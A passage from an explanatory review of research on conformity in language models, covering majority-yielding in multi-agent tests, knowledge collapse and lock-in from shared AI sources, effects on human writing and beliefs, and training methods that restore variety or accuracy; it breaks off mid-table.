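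In a further test with the original puzzle, the agents could not see one another's messages. Full agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on the discussion. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%. Those agents agreed mostly because, as copies of one model, they reasoned their way to the same answer, not because they yielded to a majority.

### Is yielding a mistake, and is it imitation?

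Other people's answers can be good evidence. Suppose a model is 90% confident in one of two answers, and five independent people, each right 60% of the time, all choose the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 54%. With ten such people, it should fall to 13%. If the model began 99% confident, it should still be 93% confident after hearing from the five. A sensible reader would therefore yield more when unsure, and would reject a word that clearly doesn't fit the sentence.

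Psychologists call this *informational influence*, as opposed to *normative influence*, which is agreeing in order to gain approval. Some results suggest that models respond to how reliable the group appears. In an image-based version of Asch's experiment by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, models yielded more to "scientists" and "judges" than to "kids" and "chatbots", according to Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026). In Weng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o abandoned correct answers 37.9% of the time when the group had been right in five earlier rounds, up from 24.4%. But Zhu and colleagues' models seem to have been swayed by the mere repetition of an answer, which would not sway a sensible reader.

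De Marzo and colleagues' first experiment largely avoids this problem because the options were arbitrary letters, so no choice was right or wrong. The prompt may still have hinted at what to do, because it described the list as the opinions of the model's friends. Someone who has no preference and wants to fit in with friends would also choose the majority's option every time.

Even a clear result about a list in the prompt is weak evidence of how a model treats its training text. A model reads a list all at once and can count it, but it learns the frequencies in its training text gradually. The same model could match those frequencies and still strongly exaggerate a majority in a list.

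A model could conform to a group because it matches the frequencies in its training text. If people in that text usually join a majority once several others have spoken, an accurate predictor will continue a conversation in the same way. This may be why the base models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment yielded more, since a transcript in which six participants have chosen B probably continues with a seventh choosing B. De Marzo and colleagues tested only assistants, so their results can't separate this kind of imitation from the effects of post-training.

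## Many people consulting the same models

People who never speak to one another can still make the same mistake if they all ask the same model. Suppose 1,001 people each answer a question by adopting the answer of a source that is right 90% of the time. If their sources are independent, about 900 of them will be right, and the chance that the majority is wrong is practically zero, as Condorcet's theorem implies. If they all use the same source, there is a 10% chance that all of them will be wrong.

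| How the 1,001 people get their answers | Each person is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | 90% | practically always |
| One shared source | 90% | 90% |
| Their own judgement, on an ordinary question | 60% | practically always |
| Their own judgement, on a popular misconception | 40% | practically never |

On ordinary questions, someone who switches from their own judgement to the shared source becomes much more accurate. If everyone switches, the majority becomes less reliable, but no individual has any reason to notice. When the question involves a popular misconception, the shared source improves both individual accuracy and the majority's reliability.

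The shared source can decide the outcome even if most people don't use it. Suppose a sixth of the population relies on it and it gives a wrong answer. If 60% of the others are right, exactly half the population is right (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5). If any more people rely on the source, most of the population will be wrong.

It also matters how the model's errors arise. A model that is right 90% of the time might always answer nine questions in ten correctly and always get the tenth wrong, so its users are all wrong on the same questions. Or it might have a 90% chance of answering any given question correctly. Then users who each receive their own random sample make largely independent mistakes, and their majority is nearly always right. A more conformist model gives its users the same answer more often, right or wrong, but users can also share an error when the model isn't conformist.

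### Losing rare ideas

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulated what happens when an AI system makes common ideas cheaper to obtain than rare ones. The simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people can each pay for a random draw from the whole curve, pay less for a draw from the AI, or do neither. Drawing from the whole curve is like doing research in an archive, while the AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle. The latest 100 draws make up public knowledge. People earn more when their draw brings public knowledge closer to the true curve, so they have a reason to look for rare ideas that others have neglected.

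Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI was no cheaper than full research, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half the price. Peterson describes the last result as 3.2 times as far from the truth as the first, but these figures give a ratio of 4.4. The distance was smaller when people learned faster from experience how much full research was worth.

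The loss grew over time only if each new generation assumed that the public knowledge it inherited covered the full range of ideas. Without this generational turnover, the tails thinned and then public knowledge stabilised.

The size of the effect depends on how much the AI leaves out. Peterson's default leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the mean. On a normal distribution, that removes 45% of the probability and reduces the standard deviation to 42% of its original value. A conformity exponent would have to be about 5.8, equivalent to a temperature of 0.17, to narrow the curve that much. When Peterson moved the cut to two standard deviations, which narrows the curve about as much as an exponent of 1.3, the effect was minimal. Judging from Parikh's checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning sharpened one model's preferences by an exponent of about 1.4. That is only one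 rough estimate, but Peterson's default assumes a far more conformist AI.

The ideas a model produces most often can also spread through text that people write themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them. A detector of AI text would not flag the article, because the journalist wrote it, even though ChatGPT chose the films. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results create a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

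Filtering training text for quality may speed up the loss of rare material. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a series of simple word-prediction models, the first on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and each later one on the output of the one before. After twelve rounds, 20% of the rare words remained in the training text. Discarding text at random did not change this figure, but keeping only text that closely resembled a reference sample of the book, as judged by its likelihood, reduced it to 2%. Le regards such filters as conformist copying because they favour what is already common. When 30% of each round's text came from the book itself, 75% of the rare words remained.

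### Models that learn from their users

In Peterson's simulation, the AI always omits the same part of the curve until a new generation arrives. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, instead study an AI that continually learns from the people it advises. Each person starts with one piece of evidence about an unknown quantity. The evidence is imprecise but not biased, so the best estimate is the plain average of everyone's evidence. In each round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to, including the AI. The AI's output a changes according to

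a(t+1) = ρ·a(t) + (1−ρ)·m(t)

where m is the average belief in its training data and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of its previous output it keeps. A low ρ means fast updating. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, but some people's evidence may have influenced it more than it should.

Suppose two thirds of the population belong to a majority group, and everyone is ten times as likely to be connected to a given member of their own group as to a given member of the other. Minority members then give about 17% of their attention to the majority, while majority members give only about 5% to the minority. Without an AI, the majority's evidence gets 77.8% of the weight in the final belief, instead of the 66.7% it should have.

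Now add an AI that gives everyone's beliefs equal weight in training, so it doesn't exaggerate the majority's share. The formula for the final belief gives these results for the majority's weight:

| Reliance on the AI | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives it 20% of their attention | 71.9% | 67.0% |
| The majority gives it 2% and the minority 50% | 84.8% | 69.0% |

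In three of the four cases, the AI brings the majority's influence closer to the ideal. But if the minority relies on a fast-updating AI that the majority mostly ignores, the result is worse than with no AI. The minority keeps absorbing an average made up mostly of the majority's views, while the majority's own views hardly change. So even an AI that matches frequencies can increase a majority's influence.

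Acemoglu and colleagues consider a range of segregation levels and every possible pattern of reliance. They prove that if updating is faster than a certain threshold, practically no choice of training weights improves on having no AI in every one of these situations. If updating is slower, some choices do. They also find that giving the majority too much weight in training (more than 80% in this example) always makes the result worse. Giving the minority more than half the weight helps only at moderate levels of segregation.

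Slow updating works well here partly because people receive no new evidence after the start. The AI's first output averages their original evidence before they have influenced one another, and a slow system preserves that average. If the facts changed, the same system would preserve outdated beliefs, so the theorem only weakly supports updating real models less often.

The paper also compares one global system with two local ones, each trained on the group that has first-hand evidence about its topic. The local systems improve learning on both topics. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the global system must use the same training weights for both.

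This advantage depends on how the comparison treats people who know nothing about a topic. The paper sets their initial belief at 0 and the correct answer at 1, so including them in training always pulls the AI away from the truth. But people often don't write about subjects they know nothing about. A large language model can also give expert text more influence in some contexts than in others, as in the earlier example of lay and expert writers, which the paper's fixed weights don't allow.

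### Lock-in

A group can also become far too confident if a model and its users count the same evidence repeatedly. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines *lock-in* as a belief becoming dominant and very hard to change. In the paper's model, each user keeps making new observations and combines them with the AI's opinion, and the AI then learns from the users' updated beliefs. Each side's opinion already includes the other's, but neither corrects for this, so both count old evidence as new.

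If N − 1 users each give the AI's stated confidence a weight of λ₂, and the AI gives each user's a weight of λ₁, the group locks in to a false belief whenever

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which old confidence is multiplied each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. With 100 users and weights of 0.08, the factor is 0.64, so the influence of old evidence fades and the group eventually finds the truth. With weights of 0.12, the factor is 1.44, and confidence in the earliest observations grows exponentially. New observations accumulate only at a steady rate, so they can never correct an early error.

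With millions of users, tiny weights would be enough to cause lock-in. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people give each individual opinion less weight as a group grows, so the condition isn't necessarily met. They also note that fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on users could prevent lock-in. The danger comes from counting evidence twice, so it could arise even if the AI reported users' average belief perfectly.

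They illustrated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, which started with opinions from a debate forum on Reddit. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to all their opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. Simple averaging would not move a balanced group to an extreme, so the model's own preferences probably contributed, as in the experiments where copies of one model played a naming game. This is weak evidence about human users, who don't all share the preferences of a single model.

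### When good advice discourages learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a different mechanism, in which the AI gives accurate advice tailored to each user. A good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People acquire both through the same effort, which they make only to improve their own decisions, but the general knowledge they produce helps everyone. When an AI advises them on their own case, they have less reason to learn, so they contribute less general knowledge. Existing general knowledge becomes outdated as the world changes, and without general knowledge even accurate advice about a particular case loses its value.

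How bad this becomes depends on the *elasticity of effort* (ε), roughly the percentage by which people reduce their effort when its reward falls by 1%. When general knowledge X is scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). The critical value of ε is therefore 4, where the two exponents are equal. For example, if X falls to a quarter of its previous level, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a sixteenth. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort falls only to a quarter, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to 1/64, so knowledge declines further.

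Above an elasticity of 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and a sufficiently accurate AI causes the same loss from any starting point. Below 4, there is no such trap, but more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, and beyond some level of accuracy people are worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider making AI advice deliberately less accurate. In their model, better sharing of what people learn always helps.

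Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the learners in the model are identical, live for one period each, and produce general knowledge only by accident. Real societies also have older experts, teachers and others whose main purpose is to preserve and pass on what they know. AI advice about particular cases would not remove their motivation to do so. Robbins argues that even a few such people would prevent knowledge from falling to zero.

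This is correct, and the original paper reaches the same result when it allows the AI to generate some general knowledge without human effort. But if the AI contributes only a little, knowledge could still stay permanently low. The objection weakens the prediction of total collapse more than it weakens the claim that accurate advice can reduce the incentive to learn.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, add that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. They discuss a study of Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites and regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. The drop is consistent with the theory, but programmers may have moved the same discussions to private channels, or used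 the time they saved for other work that adds to public knowledge.

The decline is also weak evidence about whether the elasticity exceeds 4. Even if the number of questions measured effort well, a fall of a quarter would imply an elasticity above 4 only if ChatGPT had reduced the reward for effort by less than 7%. The reduction was probably much larger for people who can get an immediate answer from a chatbot.

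Research on cultural evolution offers a less catastrophic version of the argument. In *Rogers' paradox*, as Le explains it, people can either make the effort to find out what is currently true or copy someone else without that effort. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it out subtracts 0.2. People keep switching to copying until copied answers are right only 80% of the time, at which point both options yield 0.8. Copying is then widespread, but the population is no better off than if nobody had copied. People can escape this result by checking what they copy and investigating for themselves when it fails.

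### Would using more models help?

If the 1,001 people split equally among three models with independent errors, the majority would be wrong only when at least two models were wrong. With each model right 90% of the time, this would happen on 2.8% of questions, compared with 10% if everyone used the same model. Real models often share their mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several models slows the deterioration that comes from training on AI output. They divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. The models then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them for the next round of training. They repeated this for ten rounds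 and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

A single model did best at first because it learned from the whole collection, but it deteriorated quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best. The group of 16 started badly because each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but it improved over time. When the experiment ran for 20 rounds, the best number of models was even higher. Larger models deteriorated more when there were only one or two of them, which increased the advantage of having several. The advantage remained when the researchers added 10% human text in every round or changed the temperature.

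The models differed only in which random portions of the same text they had seen, so the experiment suggests that even modest differences can help. However, dividing the text also gave each model in a large group less training per round, which may have kept it closer to its original state and accounted for part of the benefit. The test also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether people who used them would hold more varied or accurate beliefs.

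### Effects on people's writing

Writers can become more alike even if the model they share never learns from them. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) treat a writer's eventual style as a mixture of the writer's preferred style (weight 1 − λ) and the shared model's style (weight λ). If λ is 0.8 for everyone, the differences between writers shrink to a fifth of their original size. Retraining the model on the writers' output changes the style they converge towards but doesn't bring them closer together. Personalised models that each learn mostly from one writer can preserve more variety.

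Their analysis also suggests why writers might accept this. Writers themselves benefit from familiar, easily understood prose, but part of the value of a distinctive style goes to other people, so each writer may conform more than is best for the group. Thejaswi and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations, and it concerns style rather than opinions.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, found a similar conflict between individual and collective benefits. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them request one or more story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these writers' stories as better written and more enjoyable, with the largest gains among less creative writers. But these stories were also more similar to one another than those written without AI.

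The writers all drew ideas from one source, so the similarity could have arisen whether or not those ideas were common in human fiction. The result is evidence for the effect of a shared source, not for conformist transmission. It also came from a single round of writing, with no retraining on the stories.

According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that essays written with ChatGPT were much more alike across writers, and that the writers remembered their own arguments less well. Kallel and El Louadi caution that this was a small, short laboratory study. Sourati and colleagues (2026) argue in their review, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, that language models make people's perspectives and ways of reasoning more alike, as well as their wording. But a person can adopt a model's phrasing without adopting its opinions,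 so this broader claim needs evidence about beliefs.

### Effects on people's beliefs

Models can change what people believe. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write about whether social media is good for society, with an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what participants wrote and the opinions they later expressed. If millions of people used an assistant with the same bias, it could move them in the same direction. But the researchers chose the bias, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary assistants push people towards the majority view.

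Qiu and colleagues have come closest to a field test of the full feedback loop. They analyzed 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 users of a website that gave access to them. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on those related to morality, politics and religion. Over about a year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

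They also checked whether the trend changed when the website switched to a new version of a model. If newer versions had learned from users whom earlier versions had influenced, each switch might speed up the loss of variety. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could examine. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

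Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. Users' messages show what they wanted to discuss with a chatbot, which may have little to do with the range of their beliefs. A new model version may also attract different uses or respond differently for reasons unrelated to earlier users' opinions. Even a real loss of variety would not show that users' beliefs had become less accurate.

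Some of the best evidence on accuracy points the other way. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds in a short conversation that addressed this evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

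These participants probably became more like the rest of the population, since many conspiracy theories are minority views. In such cases, people's beliefs become more accurate as they become less varied. This matches the last row of the opening table, where people who rely on their own judgement are usually wrong and a good shared source helps them. However, the experimenters instructed the model to argue against the theories, so the result shows that a model can persuade people of something true, but not what happens when they consult it casually. A persuasive model that was wrong could presumably spread a falsehood in the same way.

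The human experiments therefore support the formal models' assumption that people's writing and beliefs respond to what a language model tells them, but hardly test their other assumptions. Doshi and Hauser's writers and Costello and colleagues' participants could not influence the model they used, so neither study could detect the double counting behind lock-in or the effect of updating speed. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues suggest experiments that vary an AI's training weights. Qiu and colleagues propose a browser extension that alters chatbots' answers for randomly chosen users. To test the feedback loop, researchers would also have to retrain the models on those users' later beliefs and use questions with known answers to tell agreement from error.

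## Training methods that counteract conformity

Developers who want a less conformist model may want its answers to represent the spread of opinion, or they may want it to state the truth when most people are mistaken. These aims call for different training, and training for the first can undermine the second. Suppose 70% of the public put the milk in after the tea, and 70% blame stomach ulcers on stress. An assistant chooses milk after tea more than 70% of the time, but nearly always gives the medical answer on ulcers. If its developers fine-tune it on the public's answers until it matches them, it will represent opinion on tea accurately but will also blame stress for ulcers 70% of the time.

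| Answer | Public | Assistant before | Assistant after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After" | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| "Stress" | 70% | 5% | 70% |

The assistant now represents opinion about tea accurately, but it is wrong about ulcers fourteen times as often. The training loss does not distinguish between the two questions, so the developers have to decide in advance which questions are matters of opinion.

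### Training on many people's answers

The simplest remedy for a narrow range of opinion is supervised fine-tuning on answers from many different people. The loss function stays the same, but the examples include minority answers in their real proportions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training on about 3,000 survey answers brought four small assistants close to the human level of variety.

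The share of responses that went to each answer also moved closer to the share among people. Before fine-tuning, between 32% and 76% of a model's answers would have had to change to match those of a typical demographic group on a typical question. After fine-tuning on all the available data, the figure was between 6% and 11%. The typical variety of answers stayed within 8% of the human level when the researchers compared the models with people whose answers they had not used to train the models or to decide when to stop training.

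*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tried to teach models a general skill of matching distributions that would carry over to new tasks. The training data covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individual people's survey answers and random draws from known distributions. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists several outputs in random order, and the loss is computed only on the outputs. The model has to predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by giving each possible output a probability that matches how often it occurs. It can then use each output to improve its prediction of the next.

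They applied this to three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on seven datasets from sources outside the training set. The table compares the results with those of the original base models and their developers' own assistants. The first measure is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is related to the KL divergence and is also zero for identical distributions. The second counts the different valid answers a model produced in 100 attempts, given only a description, on a separate set of 22 tasks.

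| Version | Average divergence from the target | Different valid answers in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Developer's assistant | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 |

The base models were already fairly good at matching distributions. Spectrum Tuning did better than them in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one. It had a larger advantage in following the description while keeping the variety. The varied data seem to matter more than the format. Sorensen and colleagues also trained models in the same format on a similar amount of data from tasks that test knowledge and ability. The divergence was 0.111 for those models, compared with 0.086 for models trained on the varied data.

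However, these models generally do worse than ordinary assistants on standard tests of ability, performing about as well as the base models. They also often ignore precise instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best reply and covering the full range of replies may fundamentally conflict, in which case developers might need separate models for the two jobs.

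### Rewarding good but rare answers

Preference optimisation usually trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the highest-scoring of several samples as the good example and the lowest-scoring as the bad one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps this training objective and changes only how the pairs are chosen. It treats every answer that scores close enough to the top as good and every answer close enough to the bottom as bad, then pairs the rarest good answer with the most common bad one. In the version that worked best for stories, the rarest answer is the one to which the model gives the lowest probability.

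In their main test, an assistant with 8 billion parameters listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. At one setting, training on the new pairs produced lists with 74.6% more different words than ordinary preference optimisation did, but an automatic judge scored their quality 6.4% lower. Both quality and variety were higher than before this training. In another test, every correctly formatted description of a fictional person earned the same reward. When training continually drew new samples, the number of different names, cities and jobs averaged 54% of the number of valid outputs with the new pairs, compared with 8.5% with ordinary preference optimisation.

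Lanchantin and colleagues' method increases variety, but it doesn't represent the spread of opinion, because it is meant to give all good answers similar probabilities. For the tea writers, that would mean 50% "after" and 50% "before", which is anti-conformist. If the reward model cannot distinguish a true answer from a false one, the method also favours the rarer answer, even if it is false. PopDebias, which lowers the probability of famous options, has the same weakness.

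Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which has a similar target. The method divides the reward for an answer by that answer's share of the current samples. If seven of ten sampled answers are "after" and three are "before", and each earns 1 point, the scaled rewards are 1.43 and 3.33. Training then strengthens "before" until the shares are proportional to the original rewards, so two equally rewarded answers again end up at 50% each. A developer could get 70% and 30% by setting the rewards to 0.7 and 0.3, but would have to know those shares first. On an artificial grid task with a known target, the method cut the error by about 90% in two dimensions but only about 30% in four.

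### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, change the objective itself. The usual KL penalty does two things. It discourages answers that the starting model considers unlikely, and it encourages variety. Slocum and colleagues give each part its own weight, so training maximises

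average reward + η × entropy − λ × cross-entropy with the starting model

The entropy measures how varied the new model's answers are, and the cross-entropy measures how unlikely the starting model finds them. When η equals λ, this is the ordinary objective. For two answers with starting probabilities p and 1−p and rewards r₁ and r₂, the ideal result is

q / (1−q) = (p / (1−p))^(λ/η) × exp((r₁ − r₂)/η)

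Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that the starting model considers equally likely. The reward gap is then log(80/20), and the odds in favour of the preferred answer become 4 raised to the power 1/η. With λ at 0.1, the results are:

| Entropy weight η | Share of the answer that 80% of raters prefer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary objective) | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 94.1% |
| 1 | 80% |

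The ratio η/λ acts like a temperature applied to complete answers instead of single tokens. It therefore keeps the answers in the same order of probability and doesn't produce the nonsense that often results from raising the ordinary temperature well above 1.

A developer can use the same formula to find the entropy weight that cancels the raters' typicality bias. With a bias of strength α and otherwise equally good answers, the exponent becomes k = (λ + α)/η. If λ is 0.1 and α is 0.05, an entropy weight of 0.15 restores frequency matching, so "after" returns to 70%. Representing the raters in proportion requires an entropy weight of 1, which lowers "after" to about 53%. The raters are almost evenly split because the bias gives them only a slight reason to prefer "after". The developer therefore has to choose whether to represent the text's writers or the raters.

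Slocum and colleagues tested the method on models with 7 billion parameters. On all nine pairs of measures they used, it combined quality and variety better than raising the ordinary temperature did. On the hardest school mathematics problems, it was 10% better than ordinary preference optimisation at finding a correct solution in at least one of 128 attempts. Ordinary preference optimisation did best on easy and medium problems. The new method also improved calibration on TruthfulQA without lowering accuracy.

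Quality peaked at an entropy weight well below the one that produces proportional representation, then fell as the weight rose further. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement among raters was error. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one of their datasets, and much of that may have been noise. Representing every rater in proportion preserves such errors, while exaggerating the majority removes them, as it removed the chess players' scattered blunders.

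### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized sampling increases variety without any training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for, for example, five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of a single joke. A model that nearly always gives its most likely reply will still do so, but its most likely reply to this request is a distribution. Such a model might always answer "after" when asked to choose, but reply "70% after, 30% before" when asked how the answers are divided. Software can then pick an answer at random with those probabilities.

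Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a large gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. But when they asked for the whole distribution in one reply, it gave the right percentages. Raising the temperature wouldn't have solved the problem, because for some targets the model gave one answer such a high probability that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the service allowed at most 2.

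Asking for a distribution instead of individual answers also helps in opinion research. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of 100 people and asked it to answer 100 survey questions as each one. About 46% of the answers would have had to change to match the real survey. When they asked for the overall distribution, the figure was 22%. This agrees with the earlier finding that assistants estimate the division of opinion better than they reproduce it. For researchers who need a separate answer for each simulated person, varying the wording of the question and the order of the options reduced the error by 21%.

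Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. More capable models gained more, and the researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety. They also compared a model's answers with text, which few studies do. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet stated for naming each American state were close to how often the states appear in a public collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12), while direct requests kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas. As with "potato" and "carrot", though, how often a word appears in text is not the same as how often people give it as an example.

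Asking for probabilities may contribute little to the variety of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling, which asks for answers along with their probabilities, with a plain request for all possible answers. Verbalized sampling did about as well or worse. When GPT-4o could list up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities. Coverage measures only which answers appear, so the probabilities could still be useful for representing how common each answer is.

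An assistant asked for the distribution of people's answers can report what people believe and also say what is true, as long as it keeps the two separate. For example, it can report that 70% of people blame ulcers on stress and then explain that most of them are mistaken. But software that picks one answer at random from the reported distribution would repeat the misconception 70% of the time.

Variety and accuracy may also be hard to separate inside a model. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) identified the parameters that mattered most for prompts such as "Surprise me" but not for prompts such as "Be precise", and strengthened them without training. People rated the changed models' suggested uses for everyday objects as more original and surprising but less useful. The researchers also found evidence that creative thinking and factual reasoning could not be separated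 in the models' parameters.

### Selecting and correcting the text

The methods for increasing variety either base their targets on how often people give or prefer an answer, or treat all good answers alike. You can't tell from answer counts alone that a majority is wrong, which is why the surprisingly popular rule also needs people's predictions of how others will answer. Training a model to state the truth therefore requires some outside way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

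Developers can start by choosing which text the model learns from, or by showing it some text more often. In the earlier example of lay and expert writers, experts wrote a fifth of the text, and a misconception appeared in 57% of all the text. If developers show the model each expert text four times as often, the misconception's share falls to 37.5%. A weak model that can't tell the two groups apart will then give the truth at a temperature of 0.

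Adding expert text helps a strong model less. The model still gives the misconception a probability of 70% when a prompt looks like lay writing, because the lay text is unchanged. The extra text helps mainly when the prompt leaves it unclear whether the writer is an expert. For the formal phrasing that is three times as common among experts, the ideal probability of the misconception falls from 42% to 21%. Deleting the lay texts that state the misconception would help in lay contexts too, but it would require finding them.

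The evidence that filtering training text reduces conformity is mostly indirect. Gopher's gains in truthfulness are consistent with this effect, but Gopher differed from other base models in more than its filtered text. Filtering can increase conformity if the filter favours typical text. In Le's experiment with Darwin's book, such a filter removed most of the rare words. A filter that relies on expert opinion will keep the experts' shared mistakes.

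A more targeted method is to fine-tune the model on correct answers to questions that people often get wrong. This worked well on TruthfulQA in the experiment by Joshi and colleagues, but much less well on a second set of misconceptions. Fine-tuning on false answers made the model less truthful on both, so the method depends on people supplying accurate corrections.

The form of the corrections probably matters too. An article that begins "Contrary to popular belief" teaches the model to predict a correction after that phrase. A user who asks what causes ulcers gives no such cue, so the model may still repeat the misconception as a lay writer would. Training on ordinary questions paired with correct answers teaches the model to answer correctly without the cue.

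### Rewarding answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning can reward correct answers directly when a program can check them. Suppose a model blames stress for ulcers 70% of the time, and training gives the correct answer a reward of 1 and "stress" a reward of 0. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, training at the optimum multiplies the odds of the correct answer by exp(10), or about 22,000, so the model gives it 99.99% of the time. If the reward came instead from raters, 60% of whom preferred "stress", the same procedure would make the model blame stress about 99% of the time.

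Training can reward a right answer only if the model sometimes produces it. If the right answer has a probability of 1% and each batch contains eight attempts, about 92% of batches will contain no right answer. Common methods compare each answer with the others in its batch, so a batch of only wrong answers gives no signal about which one to prefer. These methods therefore have the most trouble correcting errors that the model almost always makes.

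In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) trained small assistants on 7,500 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Across six tests, the smaller of two models solved 24.8% of problems on the first attempt, up from 20.9%. The share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose only from 44.2% to 45.4%, and on one set of school problems it fell from 77.6% to 75.5%. Much of the improvement came from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve some of the time.

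The reward can also eliminate correct alternatives. Li and colleagues simulated training in which two groups of correct answers earned the same reward. In 92% of 900 runs, one group became so rare that a batch contained fewer than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered within the next 200 updates. When both groups start equally common, chance determines which one disappears, so the model loses variety without following a majority.

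Their remedy is to save a varied set of correct solutions from the starting model and train on one again only if the model has become less likely to produce it. With this change, the smaller model solved 46.9% of problems at least once in eight attempts, and its first-attempt score stayed about the same. Accuracy and variety are compatible here because the method preserves variety only among answers that have been checked as correct.

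### When the experts are the majority

What a model can learn from a check depends on the check's source. An answer key written by doctors can train a model to reject a popular mistake about ulcers, but it will penalise the model for rejecting a mistake that doctors share. A proof checker tests the reasoning itself, so it can accept a result that contradicts what experts believe.

Many questions, such as which of two research proposals is more promising, have no check of this kind, so developers have to rely on someone's judgement. Song (2026) reports in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that human raters often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks to provide a dependable reward, and that developers increasingly use language models as judges instead. These judges tend to favour longer answers and answers from their own family of models. Combining several judges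 can average out their individual errors, but not a bias they all share.

Developers could instead reward a model for agreeing with experts' verdicts. That would train it to follow one group of experts and penalize it for disagreeing with them, even when it was right. This method would not give developers a way to find the experts' mistakes.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Aim | Evidence | Known cost or limit |
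|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | Represent opinion | Mismatch with surveys fell to 6–11% | Reproduces the public's misconceptions; too few examples can reduce variety |
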